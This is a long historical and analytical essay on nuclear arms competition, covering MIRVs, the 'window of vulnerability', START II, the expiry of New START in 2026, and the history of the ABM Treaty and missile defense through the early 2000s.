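In the late 1970s many American strategists feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to carry out such an attack. They used the phrase "window of vulnerability" for the years before the United States could respond, and Ronald Reagan took up the issue in his 1980 presidential campaign. Paul Nitze, the official who had argued in 1952 against postponing the first hydrogen bomb test, was one of the leading advocates of this view.

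Of the 1,054 American land-based missiles, 550 were Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each and the rest had one, for a total of 2,154 warheads. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s that could carry up to ten warheads each. Attacking every American silo with two warheads would take 2,108 warheads, which 211 SS-18s could carry. If each warhead had a 0.8 chance of destroying its target, about 42 American missiles would survive. The Soviets would still have 97 SS-18s and roughly 1,100 smaller land-based missiles.

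Nitze worried that the president might then not retaliate at all. The president would still have missiles on submarines, but these were suited mainly to hitting cities. If he used them against Soviet cities, the Soviets could destroy American cities with the forces they had held back. Soviet leaders who expected him not to retaliate could get their way in a crisis without firing anything.

But silos held less than a third of the warheads on American land-based and MIRVed missiles. Thirty-one submarines carried 16 Poseidons each, typically with ten warheads per missile, for a total of nearly 5,000. If only half the submarines had been at sea during a Soviet attack, about 2,500 warheads would have survived, each more than twice as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Soviet leaders would have had to risk their country's survival on an American president deciding not to use those warheads or the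 bombers that had escaped.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, questions the exchange ratio because it compares missiles with missiles, and a government that has lost its cities will hardly care that it has more missiles left than its enemy. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), he also used Soviet records to argue that Soviet missiles of the 1970s were less accurate than American analysts had feared, and that the Soviet buildup did not enable Moscow to disarm the United States.

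The American response made the problem worse in one respect. The MX missile carried ten accurate 300-kiloton warheads, enough to threaten several Soviet silos, but two Soviet warheads could destroy all ten if the missile was in a silo. Successive administrations looked for a way to protect it and never found one that Congress and the public would accept. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, concluded that submarines and bombers kept the deterrent effective and recommended putting the MX in existing silos. The Air Force began doing so in 1986.

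### The regrets, and whether a ban was possible

In December 1974, after negotiating a ceiling of 1,320 land- and sea-based MIRVed missiles for each side, Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided developing MIRVs. His aide William Hyland later called the refusal to ban them the key decision of the first SALT negotiations, and thought it had harmed American security.

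Krepon thinks Kissinger probably had thought through the consequences of MIRVs. On July 13, 1970, Kissinger sent Nixon a memo on how vulnerable American land-based missiles would become once the Soviets had MIRVs too. He and Nixon knew the risks and preferred them to going without MIRVs. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that they wanted MIRVs as a counterweight to the growing number of Soviet missiles.

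Two Russian specialists, Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, largely agree with Hyland. In their chapter of the book by Krepon and colleagues, they say that the Soviet Union built MIRVs mainly to catch up with the United States, and that the rivalry would have been far less intense and dangerous if the two governments had restrained the technology around 1970.

Hyland doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced both a MIRV ban and tight limits on missile defense through the Pentagon and persuaded the Soviets to agree. The offers at Vienna support his view, since neither government proposed to stop at a point that would have required it to give anything up. The best opportunity for a ban was probably the summer of 1968, before the first American test flights. Each side could have detected a violation in time to respond, because a country needs a series of test flights before it can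 deploy. The Soviets took about two years to go from their first tests to deployment, long enough for the United States to resume its own program. But no one knows whether Moscow would have accepted a test ban while it was behind in the technology.

MIRVs left both countries' land-based missiles more exposed, especially hurting the Soviet Union, which kept a much larger share of its warheads in silos. By the end of the Cold War each side had more than 10,000 warheads, but neither came close to being able to strike first and escape retaliation, largely because the other's submarines would have survived the attack. MIRVs left both countries less secure, with far larger arsenals and somewhat more dangerous crises, but they gave neither government a plausible way to win a nuclear war.

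### START II and the return to single warheads

In January 1993, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which would have undone much of this. The treaty prohibited land-based missiles with more than one warhead but allowed submarines to keep them, because a MIRVed missile in a silo is both a threat and a tempting target, while one on a hidden submarine is much harder to attack. A single-warhead missile in a silo is a poor target because an attacker would probably have to use two warheads to destroy one.

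START II was harder on Russia than on the United States, however. Russia depended on large MIRVed missiles in silos and would have had to replace many of them with new single-warhead missiles when it had little money. The United States could comply largely by taking warheads off missiles it already had, and could put them back later. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1996. The Russian parliament did not approve it until 2000, and only on the condition that the ABM Treaty survive. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and the next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had never taken effect.

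The United States gave up its land-based MIRVs anyway. It had retired the MX by 2005, and in June 2014 crews in Montana took the last extra warhead off a Minuteman III, ending more than 40 years of MIRVs in American silos, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The change helped the United States meet the limits of the 2010 New START treaty, but the treaty did not require it. Each country could choose its own mix of forces within the overall limits, according to TASS's *FACTBOX* on the agreement. Russia chose to keep MIRVs in its silos. American restraint did not depend on Russia's, and the United States lost little because most of its missile warheads were on submarines.

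### The spread to China and India

The Pentagon reported in 2015 that China had put several warheads on some of its DF-5 missiles. China had mastered the technology well before then. India tested a missile with MIRVs in March 2024, and Pakistan has tested one that it says can carry them. In a 2016 book, Krepon and colleagues saw no realistic prospect of a ban in Asia. They expected multiple-warhead missiles to add perhaps 200 warheads to the three countries' arsenals over 10 to 15 years, and hoped that the three would avoid targeting each other's weapons. In the same book Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on China's nuclear forces, argued that Beijing had pursued MIRVs mainly to show technical mastery, but warned that its thinking could change.

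China's buildup has since gone much faster than that forecast implied. Its arsenal doubled from 300 to 600 warheads in five years, according to figures from SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia claims US 'ignored' offers to extend nuclear arms control agreement* (2026). MIRVs account for only part of the increase. US Air Force General Andrew Gebara told Congress that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, and that it was moving toward launching on warning (Gebara (2026)). Silos full of missiles are targets, and launching on warning is one way to protect the missiles, but it carries the risk that the exchange arithmetic predicts. Gebara's testimony is an official American account, and his service is seeking money for new missiles.

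### After New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It did not count warheads in storage. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that earlier agreements also focused on missiles and bombers, so verified dismantlement of the warheads themselves would be new. Satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so the treaty relied on inspectors and data exchanges for that count. Russia closed its sites to inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, though it said it would respect the limits.

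In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. The United States did not accept, and the treaty ended on February 5, 2026. That day President Donald Trump said he wanted a "new, improved and modernised" agreement, TRT World reported, and his administration wanted China to take part. Two days later, in the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while the two countries talked. Nothing came of the talks. When the six months were up, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, quoted a source who said that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

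Opponents of extending New START thought the treaty had constrained only one side. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) argues that only the United States had to reduce its deployed forces when the treaty took effect. In 2025, Schneider had already called for more warheads on the Minuteman III as a quick response to the Russian and Chinese buildups. On this view, a limit designed for deterring one large rival is too low for deterring two. But in testimony quoted by The War Zone, a witness told a congressional armed services committee that keeping the limits for a time would serve American interests, because the United States could prepare without facing a rapid Russian increase. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warned that an American increase would lead Russia to follow and encourage China to build faster.

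Both countries can add warheads far more quickly than they can build missiles. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* that the American military has about 3,700 warheads, of which about 1,770 are deployed. The rest are in storage, and many of them could be loaded onto missiles and aircraft.

The first is to put up to three warheads back on each of the 400 Minuteman IIIs. The Air Force says it is ready to do so if ordered, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Some of the missiles would need new buses, and the cost and time required are unclear. In early March 2026 the Air Force flew a Minuteman III with two unarmed reentry vehicles. The timing drew attention, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles* notes that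 test missiles had carried three in 2023 and 2024, while the treaty was in force. The Air Force has also left open how many warheads the Minuteman's successor, the Sentinel, will carry.

The Navy could load more warheads on its submarine missiles and reopen the four launch tubes it disabled on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines to comply with the treaty. In February, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the Navy had already begun adding missiles, but this appears to have been wrong. A New York Times editorial, quoted in AlterNet's *NYT raises red flag on 'dangerous new nuclear age'*, said the Navy was still studying whether to do so, and in October Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, still counted 20 working tubes per submarine. Howard, a naval officer, is more concerned about the next class of submarines, which will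 have 192 tubes in total, compared with the 336 that the present fleet was built with.

According to the Times, these steps could more than double the deployed arsenal. The missiles could carry even more. Three warheads on each of 400 Minuteman IIIs and eight on each missile in 336 submarine tubes would come to 3,888, which is more than the whole American stockpile, so usable warheads would run out before space on the missiles did.

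Russia has complained about this stored capacity for years. In an interview with the state outlet Sputnik, its envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the end of the treaty on Washington's declared readiness to use that capacity (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). Russia decided to stay within the old limit on deployed warheads, according to the Italian newspaper il Giornale (*Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*). American officials cannot directly confirm this without inspections, and Russia also has large missiles with room for more warheads. Each government must now plan for the warheads the other could add as well as those already loaded.

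On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way negotiations on reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

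## Missile defense and the ABM Treaty, 1967 to 2001

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads with radar and destroys them with interceptors. In the 1960s both superpowers were developing such systems, and the United States built MIRVs partly to get past Soviet defenses. In the ABM Treaty of 1972, the two governments agreed not to defend their countries against each other's long-range missiles, and neither built a nationwide defense in the 30 years it lasted. The treaty deliberately left nearly every city exposed because its supporters thought that a shield would make both sides less safe.

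### Why a shield can threaten

Suppose a country has 100 interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of stopping one warhead. If an enemy strikes first with 1,000 warheads, the interceptors stop about 70 and about 930 arrive. But if the country strikes first and destroys all but 100 of the enemy's warheads, only about 30 get through when the enemy retaliates with those 100. The interceptors therefore protect the country best when it strikes first.

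The enemy's planners can make the same calculation, so they have more reason to fire first in a crisis, before they lose their weapons, and will want more warheads in peacetime. Suppose a tenth of their force would survive a first strike and the other side's 100 interceptors would stop 70 of the warheads fired in retaliation. To land 100 warheads, they would need 170 to survive, which takes a force of 1,700 instead of the 1,000 they would need without the interceptors. They could build fewer than 700 extra warheads if they made more of their existing ones hard to destroy.

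The effect of missile defense depends heavily on what the interceptors protect. Suppose each side has 100 interceptors and 1,000 missiles with one warhead each. The attacker aims one warhead at each enemy missile, and each warhead that arrives destroys its target with probability 0.9. The victim then fires all its surviving missiles at the attacker's cities.

| What each side's interceptors protect | Victim's missiles that survive | Retaliatory warheads that arrive |
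|---|---|---|
| **Nothing (no interceptors)** | 100 | 100 |
| **Cities only** | 100 | 30 |
| **Missile silos only** | 163 | 163 |
| **Cities and silos** | 163 | 93 |

Interceptors weaken retaliation if they guard only cities and strengthen it if they guard only silos. If they guard both, the two effects nearly cancel in this example. In *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense*, Savelyev (1992) argued that defenses would make a first strike harder because they would protect missiles. The attacker would need more warheads to get through, and after deep cuts in both arsenals it would not have them. His argument is weaker for the large Cold War arsenals, because an attacker with several warheads on each missile could have overwhelmed the victim's defenses and still benefited from its own.

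Critics of missile defense also argued that the defender would lose a spending race. If an interceptor works 70 percent of the time, the defender needs about 1.4 interceptors for each warhead the attacker adds. If each warhead travels with four decoy balloons that radar can't tell from it, the defender has to shoot at all five objects and needs about seven interceptors per warhead. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Congress in March 1966 that the Soviets could offset an American defense of the population for substantially less than it would cost the United States (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, 2021).

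### From the Moscow system to Glassboro

The Soviet Union was the first to deploy a missile defense, a system around Moscow that the West called Galosh. American officials suggested early on that both countries do without such systems. The PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute, quotes a Soviet official's recollection of a lunch in January 1964 with William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Foster thought both countries could renounce a major defense, which he estimated would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. The PIR Center summarizes the Soviet view at the time as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral". The Soviet Union was already building its system and was not interested in Foster's idea.

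President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), this was the first time the United States argued to Soviet leaders for limiting missile defenses. Johnson had his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, make the argument over lunch. McNamara talked about the arms race and why defenses were destabilizing. The National Security Archive (2021) quotes him as speaking that month of "what an insane road we are both following".

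Kosygin was not persuaded. According to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, a summary of the talks, he said that offensive weapons were the root of the trouble and asked what mankind could gain from an agreement that stopped defenses and let offensive weapons grow. He was willing to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together. McNamara and Johnson replied that they wanted to limit both, but Kosygin was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper. Kosygin called this a commercial approach.

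Trachtenberg and his co-authors quote Kosygin as telling McNamara that a defensive system might cost more than an offensive one but was meant to save lives, not to kill people. Read's summary does not include the remark, and Kosygin may have made it on another occasion. A record in the National Security Archive shows that he had taken the same position in London that February, when British ministers raised the subject and he rejected the cost argument as misanthropic.

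Johnson told Kosygin that he had held off authorizing a full American system so that the two governments could talk first, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Kosygin replied that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first, and the meeting ended without a date for talks. But the lunch may have had some effect. According to another document from the National Security Archive, a Soviet diplomat told an American official in August that the Soviet government had debated the question at length. The diplomat thought it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak in front of so many people instead of to Kosygin alone.

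### Sentinel, Safeguard and the Senate

In a speech on September 18, 1967, McNamara described an "action-reaction phenomenon". If the United States deployed a heavy defense across the country, he said, the Soviets would add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. He then announced that the United States would build a light defense, called Sentinel, to protect cities against the few long-range missiles that China might soon have.

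Domestic politics partly explains this odd speech. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and many members of Congress wanted a defense, especially now that Moscow had one. Burr (2000), in *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago*, notes that McNamara avoided provoking the Soviet Union by naming China as the target, while the Chiefs could hope to expand the system later. A Soviet planner would worry about exactly that possibility of expansion.

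American officials acknowledged the problem in 1969. Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defense secretary, told the Senate that others could see Sentinel as a way to protect American cities from "surviving Soviet missiles after a surprise attack by the United States". He called the original plan potentially provocative. That March, Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would have 12 sites instead of 17 and start by guarding Minuteman silos in North Dakota and Montana. Going by the table, silo defense should have worried the Soviets less, but the full plan still included a light defense of the whole country, and Burr thinks Safeguard's purposes were essentially the same as Sentinel's.

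Scientists who had advised the government on nuclear weapons were among Safeguard's most effective opponents. In 1965 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee had recommended against deploying an earlier design, partly because it would encourage the Soviet Union to build more missiles and decoys. Former science advisers to Eisenhower and Kennedy now opposed Safeguard in public. Opponents in Congress doubted that such a complicated system would work and feared it would set off a new round of the arms race. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly over the first two sites, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in the program's favor.

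In private, the government's own experts were also doubtful. The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) reported around the start of 1970 that Safeguard would only slightly increase the number of Minuteman missiles that survived a Soviet attack. Kissinger wrote in the margin of a memo about the report that "we must get PSAC out of strategy". His aide Laurence Lynn supported Safeguard, but warned him that critics could accuse the White House of "proceeding with a virtually worthless system". Both men wanted to continue anyway, in part because an active program would give the United States something to trade in arms talks.

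### How the two governments arrived at low limits

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. By then the Soviet position on missile defense had changed greatly. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, said that his country had first deployed defenses for humane reasons but now considered a race to build them dangerous. He did not rule out banning them altogether. Even a thin nationwide defense worried him, because the other side might feel that it "could evolve into a system facilitating a first strike".

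According to the PIR Center, American arguments eventually persuaded the Soviet leaders. They may also have been disappointed with their own missile defense system. The CIA reported in August 1970 that the Soviets had significantly scaled back their plans for defending Moscow, probably because they recognized that a determined attack could saturate or exhaust the defense. They may also have feared losing a technological competition with the United States. The Soviet leaders could have had all three motives, which together would have given them good reason to want strict limits.

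Nixon and Kissinger were less eager to ban missile defenses. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban was "probably not in our interest", because it would improve the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. He thought a president might show less resolve in a crisis if Soviet retaliation would be more destructive (Burr 2001, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*). Soviet fears about the purpose of a shield therefore had some basis. Kissinger valued the leverage that weaker Soviet retaliation would give the United States, although he was not planning an attack.

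The low limits that he and Nixon agreed to resulted partly from a miscalculation. In April 1970 the United States offered to restrict each side to a defense of its capital. Kissinger apparently expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped the White House get money for more Safeguard sites. But the Soviets, who could keep their Moscow system under this plan, showed interest and later reaffirmed that they would accept it. Laird worried that Congress would find out, since senators who already disliked the program were unlikely to pay for 12 sites once they knew the Soviets would accept a limit of one.

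The administration then backtracked and asked for sites to defend missile fields, although Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for them. The Soviets wanted a treaty on defenses alone, while the Americans insisted on some limits on offensive weapons too. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to negotiate a treaty on defenses and a more modest interim agreement on offensive missiles. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both in Moscow on May 26, 1972.

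### What the treaty prohibited

NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear dangers, summarizes the provisions of the ABM Treaty. The most important were these:

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| **I** | No defense of the whole country and no base for one. No defense of a region except at the permitted sites. |
| **III** | Two sites, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, each with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. |
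| **V** | No development, testing or deployment of sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based systems. |
| **VI** | No giving other missiles or radars the ability to counter long-range missiles. New early warning radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward. |
| **XII** | Each side checks compliance with its own national technical means and does not interfere with the other's or hide things from them. |
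| **XIII** | A Standing Consultative Commission, in which the two sides discuss compliance and unclear cases. |
| **XV** | Either side may withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. |

A state that wanted to cheat could have built and stored interceptors out of sight, so the negotiators paid close attention to radars. A nationwide defense needed large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once. These take years to build and are easy to spot by satellite. According to a Department of State analysis, the treaty limited such radars even when a state built them for other purposes, so that neither side could use them as the base for a nationwide system. The rule gave each side years of warning if the other began to build a nationwide defense, so restraint was less risky for both.

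Other provisions blocked quicker ways to build a defense. Neither side could build launchers that reloaded rapidly or interceptors that carried several independently guided warheads, or give its allies the systems that the treaty limited. In a separate statement, which later caused a long dispute, the two governments agreed to discuss limits on any future defense based on "other physical principles", such as lasers.

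The United States never built both of the missile defense sites that the ABM Treaty allowed. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American talking points, argued that a site in Washington would stop small or accidental attacks and give the president more time to decide, but Congress would not fund it. The Soviets had no interest in defending a missile field. So in 1974 the two governments signed a protocol that limited each country to one site and let each change its choice of location once. The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow, and the United States kept its site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, which operated only from October 1975 to February 1976 before Congress shut it down.

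### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983, American satellites found the most serious violation, a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty required early warning radars to be on the country's edge and face outward, but this one was hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Reagan administration called it a violation and suspected it was part of a nationwide defense.

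American officials were right that the radar violated the treaty, but they were probably wrong about its purpose. It would have filled a gap in Soviet warning against missiles fired from submarines in the Pacific, and building it at a legal site in the far northeast would have cost much more. The Soviets let American congressmen inspect the unfinished building in 1987. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union took it down. Moscow had its own complaints, chiefly about the new American radars in Greenland and Britain.

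Both supporters and critics of the treaty can cite this case. Satellites found the radar years before it could work, and a single radar without interceptors would not have protected the country. But the Soviet government broke a clear rule, gave a false explanation and took six years to admit the violation. The commission could hear the complaint but could not make either side comply. The United States did not respond by building its own defenses or leaving the treaty, though people who favored either step often cited the radar.

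### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He suggested that it would be better to save lives than to avenge them, an argument similar to one Kosygin had made in the 1960s. The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. Weapons in space could hit missiles while their engines were still burning, before they released their warheads.

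Reagan's speech was part of a wider change in American policy. Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, describes two schools of thought in Washington. One held that only a clear American lead could deter the Soviet Union, and the other that peace was most stable when each side was equally vulnerable to the other's weapons. The second view dominated for about a decade after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and then lost support. Njolstad attributes its decline to a conservative turn in American society, growing fear of Soviet forces and progress in defensive technology.

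Soviet leaders feared the program, as the first-strike argument predicts. Yuri Andropov, then the Soviet leader, said within days that it was meant to disarm the Soviet Union. An imperfect defense in space would have been little use against an attack by thousands of warheads, but it might have stopped much of a retaliation by the few that survived an American first strike. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader since 1985, offered very deep cuts in offensive weapons if the United States confined the program to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused and offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev did not believe he would.

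The program also conflicted with the treaty, because Article V prohibited even developing and testing space-based systems. In 1985 the administration announced a broader reading. Its lawyers argued that Article V covered only the technologies of 1972, and that the separate statement on other physical principles allowed a state to develop and test new kinds of defense as long as it did not deploy them. Reagan later said that the earlier, narrow reading could delay the program. Several of the treaty's American negotiators disputed the broader reading, and the Clinton administration returned to the narrow one.

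The negotiating record supports the critics. Burr's documents show that the two delegations worked hard on provisions to limit lasers and weapons in space, and that the American side wanted to define ABM systems in a way that would prevent competition in futuristic systems. It is hard to believe that the delegations meant to leave testing of such weapons unrestricted. Still, a treaty that depends on definitions is open to this kind of pressure whenever a party comes to want something the treaty prohibits.

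SDI never came close to producing a working shield. In 1985 Paul Nitze, by then Reagan's arms control adviser, set two conditions for a defense. It should be able to survive attack, and adding to it should cost less than adding the missiles needed to overcome it. The second condition made McNamara's cost argument a requirement, and nothing the program produced could meet it. But SDI may still have served American interests. Njolstad thinks it likely that the renewed American search for superiority, which began just as Soviet leaders were realizing that the arms race was overburdening their economy, helped speed up the end of the Cold War. If so, the competition hurt the Soviet Union far more than the United States.

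### Whether the treaty curbed the race

The ABM Treaty's preamble states that limits on defenses would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". Kissinger told Congress in June 1972 that the treaty reduced the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons. The totals for the following years are hard to reconcile with these claims. The American figures are common estimates, and the Soviet figures come from Trachtenberg and colleagues.

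| Strategic warheads | 1972 | Late 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | about 5,700 | more than 12,000 |
| **Soviet Union** | about 2,500 | more than 10,000 |

Albert Wohlstetter, the strategist who had testified about MIRVs in 1969, was one of the first to attack the idea that American actions drove the arms race. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he compared a decade of Pentagon forecasts of Soviet missile numbers with what the Soviets then built. He found that most forecasts had been too low, whereas they should have been too high if American fear were driving the race. He also found that American spending on strategic forces had been falling. This is strong evidence against the view that the United States constantly overreacted to Soviet missiles out of fear. But American officials did overestimate Soviet missile defenses in the same years, which helped the case for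 MIRVs.

In a 2021 study published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Trachtenberg and colleagues also criticize the treaty itself. The United States scaled down its defenses and then closed them, but the Soviet buildup continued. They say they found no evidence that American restraint led to Soviet restraint. They and many of the former officials they interviewed cite Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, who told Congress in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". In their view, Moscow wanted superiority and the ability to fight a nuclear war, and it signed the treaty to hold back a technology in which the Americans were ahead.

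The study also suggests that the treaty made the buildup larger. A nationwide Soviet defense would have been very expensive, and the treaty let Moscow spend the money on offensive missiles instead. William Odom, a former head of the National Security Agency, similarly wrote that the treaty appeared to have allowed the Soviets considerably more offensive weapons than they would otherwise have had. He based this on comments by Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet defense official who had worked on arms control. Detinov was in a position to know, but this is Odom's account of what he said.

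Part of this criticism is convincing. Some supporters of the treaty wrongly predicted that the Soviets would have little reason to add missiles if the United States had no defenses. The Soviet Union wanted to catch up in MIRVs and to be able to destroy American silos, and neither aim depended on American defenses. A 1995 study for the Pentagon, which Trachtenberg and colleagues quote, attributed the size of the buildup largely to the Soviet arms industry's need for steady production.

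However, the numbers do not rule out that the Soviets would have built still more if the United States had put up Safeguard's 12 sites and kept adding to them. The same Pentagon study found that the Soviets did respond to American advances in the quality of weapons, and American intelligence had judged in 1965 that missile defenses might lead them to increase their forces. Britain is a clearer example of a country responding to missile defenses. In the 1970s it spent about £1 billion on a new front end for its submarine missiles, with decoys and hardened warheads, to get past the hundred or fewer interceptors around Moscow.

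The study's comparison of the two countries is also misleading in places. It contrasts the Soviet stockpile, which nearly tripled after 1972, with an American one that peaked in the 1970s and then declined. Those totals include thousands of short-range and air defense weapons that the United States was retiring. American strategic warheads more than doubled, increasing by at least 6,000, while the Soviet Union added about 7,500. Both countries expanded their strategic forces while facing almost no missile defenses, which weakens the claim that the treaty restrained offensive weapons. The figures also weaken the claim that the Soviet Union built up its forces while the United States held back.

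Missile defense, the treaty's subject, is also one clear case of mutual restraint. For three decades neither country built the nationwide defense that the other feared, and Moscow never had more than 100 interceptors. Burr concludes that the treaty prevented a race in missile defenses and "may have marginally reduced the intensity" of the offensive competition. Ernest May and three colleagues, who wrote an official history of the competition up to 1972 for the Pentagon, found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and warned against sweeping claims about action and reaction. This evidence suggests that McNamara was right that a heavy defense would have invited a response, but wrong if he thought that giving it up would remove the other reasons for building missiles.

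### How much the two sides gave up

Restraint was easier because the defenses of the day worked poorly. Safeguard's interceptors carried nuclear warheads that would explode near the incoming ones, and the blasts could blind the system's own radars. Even the companies that designed the system thought its radars could not tell warheads from decoys. Pentagon analysts expected an all-out attack to overwhelm it, with only a handful of Minuteman missiles surviving. The Soviets had judged the defense of Moscow similarly. In terms of the simple game, being the only side with the weapon was worth little more than both sides holding back, so neither government was strongly tempted to cheat.

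Each side had reason to fear even these poor defenses, partly because a system too weak to stop a full attack might still stop a small, disorganized retaliation. Planners also had to allow for improvements. A missile takes many years to develop, so a government that waited until the other side's defenses worked might be unable to respond in time. Under the treaty, both governments gave up an uncertain future capability as well as a poor existing one, and the United States, which had better electronics, probably gave up more.

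Savelyev doubted that the two countries had ever followed the theory behind the treaty. If they had believed in stability, he argued, they would not have built MIRVs or put missiles in fixed silos. Writing in 1992, he thought the countries were no longer enemies and should stop planning as if they were. That June, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin had agreed to work on a joint defense against limited missile attacks. Savelyev wanted the two sides to replace the treaty with an agreement to keep each other informed of their programs, but the Russian government preferred to keep the treaty.

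The treaty came under more strain when American officials began to worry about a few missiles from North Korea or Iraq, against which even a modest defense might be useful. In January 2000 the Clinton administration proposed amendments that would have allowed 100 interceptors in Alaska, and assured Russia that they would not weaken its deterrent. Russian officials feared, as Semenov had in 1969, that a limited system could grow into a larger one. They refused to change the treaty, and in December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice of withdrawal that Article XV required.

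## Missile defense since the treaty ended

The United States left the ABM Treaty on June 13, 2002, six months after President George W. Bush gave notice. The years since then are only a rough test of what the treaty had prevented, because much else changed, including China's wealth, American conventional weapons and Russia's relations with the West. If the treaty had been holding back a race in missile defenses, that race should have started after 2002. If it had also discouraged offensive weapons, Russia and China should have built more of them.

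### Bush's reasons and Moscow's reaction

Bush said that the treaty belonged to a time when two superpowers threatened each other, and that it kept his government from protecting Americans against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea had fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in 1998, and the attacks of September 11, 2001, had made it easier to believe that an enemy might strike without fearing retaliation. Bush also had a practical reason to leave the treaty, because it prohibited tests of sea-based and mobile defenses. In October 2001 the Pentagon postponed several tests that might have violated it.

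The cost was very uncertain. In January 2002, the Congressional Budget Office, which analyzes spending for Congress, estimated that a ground-based system would cost $23 billion to $64 billion through 2015 (Boese, *Congressional Budget Office Projects Missile Defense Costs*). The office estimated that an orbiting laser system would cost $56 billion to $68 billion through 2025.

On the day Bush announced the withdrawal, President Vladimir Putin called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia abandoned START II, but in May 2002 Putin and Bush signed a new treaty that limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. New START later lowered the limit to 1,550. Russia had about 5,000 such warheads when the ABM Treaty ended, so its deployed force shrank by more than two-thirds over the next 16 years.

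This is evidence that the treaty was not the only thing keeping offensive arsenals from growing. But in 2002 Russia was short of money, its Soviet-era missiles were wearing out, and the defense it might have to overcome did not exist yet. Putin's tone hardened in 2007, when the Bush administration planned to put ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. President Barack Obama replaced that plan in 2009 with one for shorter-range interceptors.

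### Forty-four interceptors

In December 2002 Bush ordered the military to field a missile defense within two years. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system launches interceptors from silos, and each interceptor releases a small vehicle that destroys a warhead in space by colliding with it. The Army put the first interceptor into its silo in Alaska in 2004. The system has had 44 interceptors since 2017, 40 in Alaska and four in California.

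The ABM Treaty allowed 100 interceptors at one site. In the more than two decades since it ended, the United States has built fewer than half that many long-range interceptors. Russia kept its defense of Moscow but did not build a nationwide one. By this measure, cost and technical difficulty restrained missile defense more than the treaty did, at least by 2002. The treaty may have mattered more in 1972, because the United States planned 12 sites and had begun to build.

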